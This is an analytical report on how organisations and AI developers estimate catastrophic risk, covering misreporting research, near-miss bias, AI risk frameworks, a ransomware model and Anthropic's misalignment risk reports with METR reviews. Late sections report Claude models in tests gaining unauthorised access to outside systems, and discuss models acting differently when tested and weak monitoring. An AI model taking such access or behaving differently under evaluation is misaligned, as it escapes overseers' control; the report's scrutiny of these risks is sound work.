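Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal setting as a motivator of unethical behavior*, tested whether a goal can lead people to misreport even when, unlike the auditors in Gujarat, they have no money at stake. In their laboratory experiment, participants made words from sets of letters and scored their own work. Some had a specific goal and others were told to do their best. People who missed their goal were more likely to overstate what they had done than people told to do their best, whether or not reaching the goal earned them money. The effect was particularly strong among people who had fallen just short.

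The result when no money was at stake is more worrying for anyone designing a risk threshold. The milder consequences that Koessler and colleagues suggested for crossing a threshold are still likely to help, but the experiment suggests that some people will slightly misreport a figure just to say they met the target.

The effect on people who narrowly missed also fits the theory, in which companies slightly over a threshold can most easily get away with a low estimate. But overstating a score in a word game hurts nobody. An engineer who knows that people could die may be more careful, or may find it easier to believe a generous assumption.

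Goals also get people to work harder. Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues argue in *Goals Gone Wild* that researchers have overstated the benefits of goals and largely ignored the harm, but they acknowledge that hundreds of studies have found specific, challenging goals improve performance. A risk target could therefore lead one engineer to add a valve and another to adjust a failure rate in the calculation. An experiment that measures only cheating can't show which effect is larger.

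The Gujarat trial comes closer, because the researchers measured both the reports and the pollution. Both groups of plants faced the same legal limits. With unreliable audits, many plants ignored the limits and filed false readings. When the audits improved, the dirtiest plants cut their pollution. In that trial at least, the harm from the target depended mostly on whether the audits were reliable.

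### Lucky escapes

A near miss is an event that had a real chance of ending in disaster but, by luck, did not. People can learn opposite lessons from the same near miss. If a rocket comes back with a scorched seal, an engineer can conclude that the seal is failing or that it works even when scorched.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure, depending on the version of the story. Participants rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, and significantly differently after a failure. An organisation that judges its managers this way gives them little reason to investigate near misses.

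In the second set of experiments, students made the risky decisions themselves. They operated a simulated Mars rover, with estimates of how likely it was to damage its wheels, and earned money based on their performance. In one version, Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same failure data but gave one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option.

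That could be sensible, since a system that keeps surviving may be safer than anyone thought. Whether it is depends on what the near miss reveals. Suppose an engineer thinks a spacecraft is equally likely to be fragile or sound:

| | Chance of failure per flight | Chance of a near miss per flight |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile design | 10% | 30% |
| Sound design | 1% | 3% |

Before any flights, the engineer should put the risk at 5.5%, the average of the two failure rates. If the first flight is a near miss, the design is ten times as likely to be fragile as sound, and the estimated risk of the next flight rises to 9.2%. But an engineer who records the near miss only as "no accident" will instead lower the estimate slightly, to 5.3%.

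Dillon and Tinsley considered whether participants were updating their probabilities in a similar way, but concluded that this was not the main explanation. People felt safer after a near miss without necessarily thinking that the probability of failure had fallen. Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near-miss events*, gives the related explanation that people neglect the general failure rate and give too much weight to the details of the case in front of them.

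People in these experiments became complacent because of a lucky outcome, so an organisation can have the same problem even if it never states a risk. But if people can feel safer while still accepting the same probability, printing an honest 1 in 100 at the top of a report won't keep them alert.

### Turning a near miss into a warning

The way a near miss is described strongly affects how people respond to it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied decisions about evacuating for a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger next time and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that "almost happened" took more precautions. The pattern held for people with different levels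 of expertise.

A hurricane near miss, for example, can be described as a storm that missed the house or as one that brought down a tree just beside it. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, found that people who had read about a harmless near miss took fewer precautions than people who had read about one with obvious signs of damage, or about none at all. Reading about the harmless near miss made people more optimistic in general but did not change their basic appetite for risk.

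Someone still has to decide which description is right, and the person writing the report may prefer the comforting one. NASA officials could have described the damaged O-rings either way, and they chose "a safety factor of three".

In *Close encounters*, an article on hurricane research, Dillon argues that officials who issue warnings may not get people to act by giving them only the facts about costs and probabilities, because people with different experiences of near misses will respond differently to the same facts. This suggests that a company with a risk threshold should report close calls alongside the estimate and say what would have happened with slightly worse luck.

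None of these experiments directly tests whether stated risk numbers make people complacent. To test this, researchers would have to tell some participants that a risk was below an acceptable limit, tell others nothing, and measure how carefully each group watched for trouble. Since watching less can be a sensible response to a small risk, they would also need to include warning signs that contradicted the stated figure and see whether the reassured group was slower to notice or report them. Control-room operators in a training simulator would be good subjects.

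### Precise figures and admitted doubt

False precision does harm only if readers take an exact figure as a sign of good evidence. In *Show Me the Numbers*, Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014) found that people treated a more precise estimate as a sign that the person giving it was more confident. This inference is usually fair in conversation, since someone who says a train leaves at 10:42 has probably looked it up. It works badly for calculated risks, because a model can produce as many digits as anyone wants. NASA's figure of 1 in 85 for the shuttle sounds better founded than "about 1 in 100", but the evidence behind it could not distinguish the two.

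In survey experiments for *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) presented national security professionals with hypothetical decisions. Some participants received probabilities as numbers and others as words. Those who received numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. These results contradict the common criticism that numbers make decision-makers overconfident.

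When the professionals had to estimate probabilities themselves, however, using numbers made their overconfidence worse, particularly among those who were worst at estimating. So the danger may lie more with the people who produce risk figures than with those who read them. A company that asks its own staff for probabilities may get the most extreme answers from its least reliable estimators. It also has reason to record the estimates and check them against outcomes, since an analyst who says 95% and is right 70% of the time can't otherwise learn this. Friedman and colleagues thought that training might correct the bias.

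Their finding about readers is also some evidence against the claim that risk numbers make people complacent, since the numbers made participants more cautious. But the participants were deciding whether to take a risky action, and none had been told that the risk was already low enough.

Officials sometimes worry that the public will trust them less if they publish a range instead of a single figure. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on this with 5,780 people, including a preregistered replication with a national sample and an experiment on the BBC News website. People noticed the uncertainty, but it reduced their trust in the number and its source only slightly, and mostly when it was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range.

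The fear that a range would alarm people is therefore a weak excuse for a company to publish a single figure. But the experiments dealt with topics such as migration and global warming, where ranges are typically much narrower than for a rare catastrophe. Readers who accept that a statistic could be a few per cent higher may react differently to a risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000.

### From an hour in a laboratory to a career

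The Gujarat trial requires the least extrapolation, because its subjects were real firms that could lose business by telling the truth. But it covered only one industry in one state, where almost nobody was checking the auditors. Firms under closer supervision may cheat less, though the German banks, which had far more supervision, also reported lower risks when they gained from doing so. The trial and the bank field study have very different weaknesses, so together they are stronger evidence than either is alone.

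The laboratory studies are harder to apply. The usual complaint is that students are not engineers, but this may matter less than it seems, because experience in a dangerous job doesn't appear to stop people from judging decisions by their results. NASA's staff rated the lucky manager much as the students did. *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias* (Dolan, 2024) describes a study in which outcomes also swayed pilots' judgments of decisions in simulated flights.

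The artificial setting is a more serious limitation. Participants read a paragraph and make a choice without pressure from colleagues or a boss, so real decisions can turn out differently. Dillon describes research by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter on two hurricanes in 1996. Many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor role in people's decisions about whether to leave. The new forecast, their neighbours' behaviour and the risk to their own homes may have mattered more than the memory of a false alarm.

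Organisations can also counteract the effect. Peter Madsen and colleagues studied NASA's records of anomalies and found that the agency recognised more near misses when its leaders emphasised safety and the importance of the project, the engineering magazine Design World reports. The shuttle Columbia flew its last mission in a period when few near misses were being reported. The study was observational, so other changes at NASA could explain part of the pattern. But the pattern, which comes from people doing their jobs, agrees with the experiments on framing.

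An organisation can also make the effect worse. A participant who dismisses a near miss in an experiment affects one decision, but in the normalization of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA, each decision became the precedent for the next over a period of years. A one-hour experiment can capture only the first step of that process.

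## Proposals and rules that ask AI developers for risk estimates

AI developers have not yet had to meet a numerical limit on catastrophic risk, so there is no record of how they behave under one. So far there are several proposals, a few trial calculations, and some laws that do not require a number.

### Letting a number inform the decision

Koessler and colleagues propose that companies use a risk limit to help set capability thresholds, by modelling how each capability could lead to harm. The resulting risk estimate would inform the threshold but not determine it. A company could therefore keep a threshold that is too lenient by its own estimate if the capability is very useful or there are good reasons to distrust the estimate.

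This reduces the pressure to distort the number, but a company can nearly always find a reason to distrust an estimate it dislikes. A one-way rule might work better, in which a high estimate can tighten the capability threshold but a low one can never loosen it.

The company also has to choose the period its estimate covers. Koessler and colleagues note that 12 months would fit the business year, but that developing a biological weapon may take several years. If a terrorist group needs three years, a company that looks only 12 months ahead could truthfully report almost no risk. A company that copies a risk limit from another industry also has a wide range to choose from. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the yearly chance that regulators accept ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

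### From a risk limit to a test score

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, give the risk number a more binding role. They want regulators to set the limit on risk eventually, and companies to set and publish their own until then. The company translates the limit into pairs of measurable thresholds, one for the model's capabilities and one for its safeguards. Development stops if the model reaches the capability threshold and its safeguards don't meet the safeguard threshold.

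Campos and colleagues give an invented example that uses Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. If a model solves 60% of them, the company must protect it to a specified level of security, to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. An auditor can rerun Cybench and inspect the security. Checking that a score of 60% corresponds to a 1% risk is much harder, because that link would come from asking experts how much each ability helps an attacker. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that establishing such links is still difficult.

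Where damage is hard to measure, they would accept a limit on the probability of a described event, such as a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If the risk stayed at that limit each year, the chance of at least one such event in ten years would be 65%.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, proposes calculating the risk with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which the probability of each depends on the ones that feed into it. For example, an email might fool 10% of employees if an AI system is good at personalising it and 2% if not. An analyst who thinks the two cases equally likely would expect it to fool 6%. If a trial then makes the analyst 90% sure that the system is good at personalising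 the email, the estimate rises to 9.2%, and the probability of every later step in the network changes too.

With this method, analysts can see which evidence changed the result and update one part without starting again. But the method can't supply the 10% and the 2%. Jackson and colleagues use phishing as a case study and do not propose a definitive threshold.

### A bound that depends on a model of the world

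*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, makes the more ambitious proposal that developers prove a limit on harm. This requires a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or that the probability of it failing to do so is below some limit.

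Outsiders could check such a proof without trusting the company. For an AI system that controls a chemical reactor, engineers might model the temperatures and pressures well enough for the proof to be useful. But the proof covers only what is in the world model. If the model leaves out the possibility that a technician switches off an alarm, the proven limit doesn't apply once that happens. For a general-purpose chatbot, the world model would have to include how millions of people might use its answers.

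A company that wanted a low risk estimate would no longer adjust the calculation, but it could still choose a world model whose assumptions lead to a low estimate. This is an improvement if those assumptions are public, because critics would know what to check.

### A ransomware estimate, step by step

The most detailed public attempt to calculate harm from AI misuse is probably Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and published the full working for one. In it, gangs of about ten people break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal their data, encrypt their files and demand a ransom. The first step was to estimate the yearly damage without AI:

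10 gangs × 200 attacks each × 6.4% chance of success × $0.8 million per success = $102 million

Murray and colleagues started their estimate of the number of gangs from LockBit, a group that supplied ransomware to about 190 affiliates, the criminals who carry out the attacks. From this, they assumed that the eight main groups had 700 affiliates between them, that 200 of these were ten-person gangs, and that 40% of those gangs attacked companies of the right size. They assumed that 40% of the remaining gangs both stole and encrypted data. A survey found that about 29% of attacks began with a software flaw of the relevant kind, and applying that share left about 10 gangs.

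The 6.4% is the product of the probabilities of nine steps that an attacker must complete, such as getting into the network (60%) and running malicious code there (50%). These probabilities are judgments, some of them informed by statistics on backups and security software. The cost per attack has the best data. Recovery costs for companies of this size averaged $638,000 in a survey, and about 30% of victims pay the ransom, according to two sources.

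Murray and colleagues gave low and high values for each input, meant to leave a 5% chance of error on either side. Changing one input at a time has these effects:

| Input | Main basis | Low, best and high values | Yearly damage at the low and high values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | Assumptions built on LockBit's size | 1, 10, 40 | $10 million, $410 million |
| Attacks per gang per year | Guesses about staff time and income | 75, 200, 500 | $38 million, $256 million |
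| Chance of getting into the network | Judgment | 25%, 60%, 90% | $43 million, $154 million |
| Chance of running malicious code | Judgment | 20%, 50%, 90% | $41 million, $184 million |
| Recovery cost | Company survey | $0.3 million, $0.65 million, $1.5 million | $60 million, $213 million |
| Average ransom, counting victims who don't pay | Survey and payment data | $50,000, $165,000, $400,000 | $90 million, $134 million |

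One guess, the number of gangs, can therefore move the answer 40-fold.

The estimated number of attempted attacks is less certain than its range suggests, because few failed attacks are recorded. One of the three calculations behind the estimate started with 3 to 4 successful attacks per person per year, divided by a 10% success rate, and multiplied by ten people to get 350 attempts per gang. Using the model's own success rate of 6.4% would give about 550. The starting figure, which came from LockBit, was also per affiliate, and elsewhere the model treats an affiliate as a whole gang. If the figure is per gang, each gang makes about 35 attempts a year and the total damage falls to $18 million. However, court records of two convicted affiliates support the per-person reading, so the original calculation may be right.

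Scaling up the model's ransom income to all affiliates gives about $600 million a year, not far from the $813 million that victims worldwide reportedly paid in 2024. This makes an enormous error in ransom income less likely, but it provides little evidence about recovery costs, which make up four-fifths of the estimated damage.

### Adding AI to the estimate

Murray and colleagues then asked how each input would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve particular hacking exercises. No data link performance on these exercises to crime, so they relied on opinion. For the ransomware scenario, they recruited nine human experts, who made estimates, discussed them and revised them. They also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five security experts, and used only these simulated experts for the other eight scenarios.

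With the AI systems available in October 2025, the simulated experts' answers implied a most likely figure of $103 million a year for the ransomware scenario, with a 90% range from $9 million to $1.7 billion. With AI that could solve every exercise, the most likely figure was $196 million, with a range from $30 million to $2.9 billion. If a regulator set a limit of $500 million, a company could quote the most likely figure in either case to argue that it met the limit, while a critic could quote the top of the range to argue that it didn't. The human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated ones, in some cases more than ten times as large.

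Some of the links are weak. For example, the estimated size of the ransom depends on the Cybench score, although Murray and colleagues concede that the two probably have little to do with each other.

In two of the nine scenarios, AI appeared to reduce the risk, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead skilled attackers. The simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the original ones, which cut off the high values and lowered the average. The formula for quantities calculates the average by adding the lowest value, four times the most likely value, and the highest value, then dividing by six. With values of 1, 10 and 40 gangs, the average is 13.5. If an expert lowers only the highest value, to 20, the average falls to 10.2. False precision can therefore make a risk look smaller even when the best guess stays the same, and a company could do this on purpose.

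Such a model can also become outdated. In its estimate without AI, a ten-person gang succeeds about 13 times a year. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in an extortion campaign against 17 organisations in one month in early 2025. The criminal stole data without encrypting files, which is easier than doing both, but the case suggests that the number of people needed for an attack can change quickly.

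Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that experts could see where they disagree, and the exercise achieves that. Readers can see that the number of gangs matters more than the size of the ransom, and they can argue about how to count gangs.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the Act. The Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

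Under that chapter, companies must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over an AI system. A company may give the estimate in numbers, such as a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros, or in words, such as an "unlikely" probability and a "high" impact.

Companies must also define measurable risk tiers for the main risks. The tiers must be based on what the model can do, and include at least one that the model has not reached. Companies may add risk estimates to the definitions. They must explain how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why that is justified. The Code therefore requires acceptance criteria but lets companies write them, the arrangement that Abrahamsen and Aven criticised in the Norwegian oil industry.

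The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for abilities the model may gain later, tests that fail to bring out everything it can do, and safeguards that people get around. Companies should also consider how accurate similar assessments have been. The Code doesn't set the size of the margin. An inspector could check whether a company had left a threefold margin for a calculated risk of 1 in 1,000, but nobody can check whether "unlikely" is far enough below "acceptable".

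Companies are supposed to use risk estimation methods that are at least state of the art, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on what those methods are. It also notes that most AI risk standards predate general-purpose systems.

As of early December 2026, no US federal statute required AI developers to state a probability of catastrophe. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, the main state law in force, doesn't require one either. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assess catastrophic risk. The Act sets numerical thresholds for the severity of a catastrophe, which is a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, but for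 likelihood it refers only to a "foreseeable and material risk". New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, doesn't require a probability.

California also penalises materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. This should discourage lies, but it may also discourage companies from giving numerical estimates, because it is easier to show that an estimate of 1 in 100,000 was unreasonable than to show that it was unreasonable to call the risk "low".

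### The dispute over extinction

The ransomware model at least starts from crimes that have happened, while estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity have no such past events to start from. In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should not base policy on these extinction estimates.

They considered three ways to support a probability. The first is a record of similar events, as insurers have for car crashes, but AI has never caused an extinction and no past event is similar enough to use instead. The second is a well-tested theory, but none exists for this risk. The third is personal judgment, which they regard as guesswork expressed in numbers. Forecasters who do well on elections or wars haven't shown that they can estimate the chances of very rare events, since even a long record contains too few such events to measure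 their accuracy.

Surveys offer some support for this view. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5%. They asked other researchers for the chance of this happening because people couldn't control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. The narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so the wording of the question seems to have affected the answers more than what the researchers knew.

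Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that legitimacy requires a government to justify restrictions on what people may do in terms those people could reasonably accept, and that a contested guess doesn't do this. They still recommend acting, but prefer policies that would be worthwhile even if the extinction risk were negligible.

The usual reply is that decisions imply a probability anyway. Suppose a government rejects a rule that would cost $1 billion a year and halve the yearly chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. If it cares only about expected costs, it has acted as though that chance is below 1 in 5,000. Refusing to state a figure doesn't avoid this judgment, and Koessler and colleagues make the same point about companies that release models.

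That is right, but it proves less than its supporters sometimes suggest. The decision implies only an upper limit on the government's estimate of the risk, and even that depends on its other beliefs, such as whether the rule would work. People who have to judge the risk may also judge it badly. The calculation does provide a break-even point. If every credible estimate is above 1 in 5,000, people can disagree about whether the risk is 1% or 10% and still agree on the rule. The disagreement that matters is then whether anyone can rule out a much lower figure, such as 1 in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can, and a survey of opinions doesn't do much to answer their objection.

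Their objection is weaker for narrower harms. Police can count ransomware gangs, and experimenters can measure whether an AI system helps someone break into a test network. An estimate built from these measurements can still be very wrong, but researchers can find out which ones are wrong and improve them.

### Which safeguards have people tried?

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) collected the views of 166 specialists in late 2024. Participants generally agreed that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold, and that reliable ways to estimate risk are lacking. These are opinions given in response to prepared statements, so they don't show how often companies underestimate risks.

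One proposed safeguard is to divide the estimate into steps and assign them to separate assessors. Researchers have tried only the first part. Murray and colleagues divided each attack into steps, but every human expert in the ransomware study estimated all of the some 50 inputs that the researchers asked about, so an expert who wanted a low total could have lowered every step a little. In a 2024 experiment, OpenAI divided the making of a biological weapon into five stages, but it measured whether GPT-4 helped people with each stage and did not ask independent assessors for probabilities.

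Assessors who are kept fully separate may picture different attacks, much as the ammonia store teams at first pictured different pipes. The chance that an attacker can move through a network depends on how they got in, so someone who assesses only the later step has to know what the earlier one achieved. A written description of the attack, agreed before anyone gives a figure, would help.

Outside assessment is further along, as independent organisations already test AI models. The EU's Code requires outside evaluators for the riskiest models unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. But these evaluators mostly measure what a model can do, so the company still judges how much risk those abilities create.

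Outside assessors also depend on the company for access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information. It describes four levels of assurance and places the best current practice at the first. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. The paper calls for rules to stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, and for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. The reform in Gujarat stopped such shopping and changed how auditors were paid, but AI companies still mostly choose their own assessors.

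Independence also doesn't guarantee a representative sample of opinion. Murray and colleagues approached 43 security experts and nine agreed to take part. Those nine may have been unusually worried about AI, or unusually confident that the risk can be quantified.

The third safeguard is for regulators to make their own estimates. Government institutes in Britain and the United States test advanced models, but no regulator seems to have published its own probability that a particular model will cause a catastrophe. Most may be unable to make a complete estimate. However, Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about how many malicious actors there are and what they want. In the ransomware model, the number of gangs affected the result more than any other input. A regulator could supply that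 figure, with a range, and require every company to use it. A company could then lower its total only by changing the parts of the calculation that outsiders can test.

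## How AI developers have rated their own risks

The law mostly lets AI developers set their own risk thresholds, and most have written them in words rather than numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' plans for managing catastrophic risks. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. Thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without stating a condition that an outsider could measure.

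The scores reflect a standard that not everyone shares. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from the framework by Campos and colleagues, who want explicit limits on risk, and the two papers share some authors. A company that relied mainly on capability thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues advise, could lose marks for it. The scores also cover what companies promised, not what they did. Even a company that copied the best practice found among the twelve would score only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, the lowest of the four areas.

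Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, which can lead to the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum describes. If five companies release models in turn, and each accepts 10% more risk than the riskiest model already available, the fifth model will be 61% riskier than the riskiest model available at the start.

### A limit on test scores

xAI, which makes the Grok models, is an exception. Its August 2025 framework allowed it to release a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons. The model also had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a public test of whether a model makes false statements under pressure.

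These limits are easier to check than "acceptable", especially the second, because anyone with access to the model can run MASK. But a company can meet a limit on a test score without reducing the risk. Suppose a model answers 10 of 100 dangerous questions, twice the limit. If the company adds 150 questions that the model always refuses, the model answers 10 of 250, or 4%, and passes. Training the model on the listed questions could also lower the score without reducing the risk, as in the causal variant of Goodhart's law. This weakness in the rule is not evidence that xAI exploited it.

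xAI's limit allows a model to lie half the time, which is so lenient that a developer wouldn't need to game it. No one has an established way to estimate how much harm a model does by lying that often, so a model could be well within the limit and still be dangerous. But because xAI published the figure, critics can object that it is far too high.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has rated the risk of misalignment in three reports. Misalignment is when an AI system acts on goals its developers did not intend, for example by sabotaging safety research. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gave the first rating, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026 the second, and its *Risk Report* for August 2026 the third. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed all three, starting with its *Review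 of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

| Published | Main models assessed | Anthropic's rating | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible | Agreed, with doubts about some of the argument and evidence |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Agreed, but found several steps weak |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low | Agreed, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |

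Each rating is a word rather than a probability, so a reader who sees "very low" change to "low" can't tell whether the estimate doubled or rose a hundredfold. The models also changed between reports, so a higher rating doesn't mean that the earlier ones were wrong. Bowman and colleagues explained that they called their document a "risk report" because they were not arguing that Anthropic had achieved any level of risk set in advance. Without a threshold to meet, they had one less reason to understate the risk.

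Verbal ratings are also hard to combine. In the August report, Anthropic concludes that severe, hidden and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". It bases this on four lines of evidence, including its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones. It says two of the four make such misalignment "unlikely" and the other two make it "somewhat unlikely". Whether the four together justify "very unlikely" depends on how much they overlap.

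Suppose someone starts with even odds of misalignment. Evidence that makes it "unlikely" would, on its own, lower the odds to 1 to 4, and evidence that makes it "somewhat unlikely" would lower them to 1 to 2. If the four lines of evidence are independent, together they lower the odds to 1 to 64, a chance of about 1.5%. If they all depend on the same observations, the chance stays near 20%. A reader who has only the words can't check how the evidence was combined.

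### The incidents behind the change

Anthropic attributed the higher rating to incidents in tests of its models' hacking ability. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. In four cases, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found three of these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them in July. The search missed some transcripts, and staff found the fourth incident in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

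According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but raised the rating because it was less certain. This fits the formula that Ord and colleagues proposed, since the risk if the argument was sound had hardly changed, but the chance that the argument was flawed had gone up.

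Anthropic had a copy of Mythos 5 review the draft, with access to internal messages and documents, and published the result. The review described the change of rating as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. If Anthropic had defined the boundary between "very low" and "low", those people might still have disagreed, but outsiders would know what they disagreed about.

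The fourth incident also weakens the February rating. It happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model Anthropic rated a month later. Part of Anthropic's case for the rating was that people had used its earlier models so widely that it would probably have seen warning signs if any of them had been consistently pursuing bad goals. That argument depends on Anthropic noticing warning signs, and it took about seven months to notice this incident. The incident doesn't show that Claude had such goals, since Claude had been told that the systems were simulated.

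METR had relied on similar evidence. It said its confidence in the February rating came partly from the weeks in which people had already used Opus 4.6 without major incidents or dramatic new abilities. The lack of dramatic new abilities was useful evidence about what the model could do, but the lack of incidents was weaker evidence because a few weeks without a known incident can't rule out a rare disaster, and some incidents go unnoticed. METR's main disagreement was about the tests. It thought the model might behave differently when it could tell it was being tested, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed.

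### Agreeing for different reasons

METR's review of the August rating was more critical. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

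Two people can agree on a risk today and still expect very different risks from the next model. Suppose a catastrophe requires that a model tries to cause one, is able to, and gets past the safeguards. The company and the reviewer in this invented example both start at 1 in 10,000:

| | Company's estimate | Reviewer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Model tries | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| Model is able to, if it tries | 1 in 10 | 1 in 500 |
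| Safeguards fail, if it is able to | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
| Risk today | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Risk if the next model's chance of being able to is 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 40 |

METR's risk estimate for the next model is 50 times Anthropic's. METR agreed with Anthropic about today's risk, but that agreement did not support Anthropic's view of its own safeguards, and quoting it as an endorsement of the company's safety methods misreads it. A rating that depends on a model's limited ability no longer holds once that ability improves, and AI companies are working to improve it.

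### A threshold that tests could no longer measure

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, since faster research could make every other danger arrive sooner. An earlier version of its policy set the threshold at a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. By early 2026 it was hard to tell whether Claude had reached this threshold. Anthropic made the cautious choice to write the sabotage report that the threshold required anyway, to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective assessments" of ability.

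Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in late February, set a trigger at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Nobody can measure this directly, even though it sounds exact. Someone has to judge how fast progress would have been without the model, and how much of any speedup came from the model rather than from extra computing power.

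Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from automated research as very low. In May, METR found that the evidence did not adequately support this rating. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model, but METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also focused its argument on full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before that point.

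The miscounted answer probably made little difference to the result. If none of 15 people surveyed says yes, up to 18% of similar staff might still say yes, at 95% confidence. With 16 people, the figure is 17%. The error matters more as a sign of careless checking, and it made the result look more reassuring. The small sample is the bigger problem, because even a unanimous "no" from so few people can't support a rating of "very low".

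METR said it would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field of research. It kept its criticism in the updated version of its review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic's conclusion could therefore be right even though its argument was inadequate, and a reader who checked only whether METR agreed would have missed the problem with the argument.

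In August, Anthropic admitted that it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. If one model scores 98% on a test and a much better one scores 99%, the test can't show how much better it is. Anthropic had also revised its threshold for automated research again since the February report. It reported that AI had made its own research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It now rated the risk as low, a rating that *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the cybersecurity parts, says it held with noticeably less conviction.

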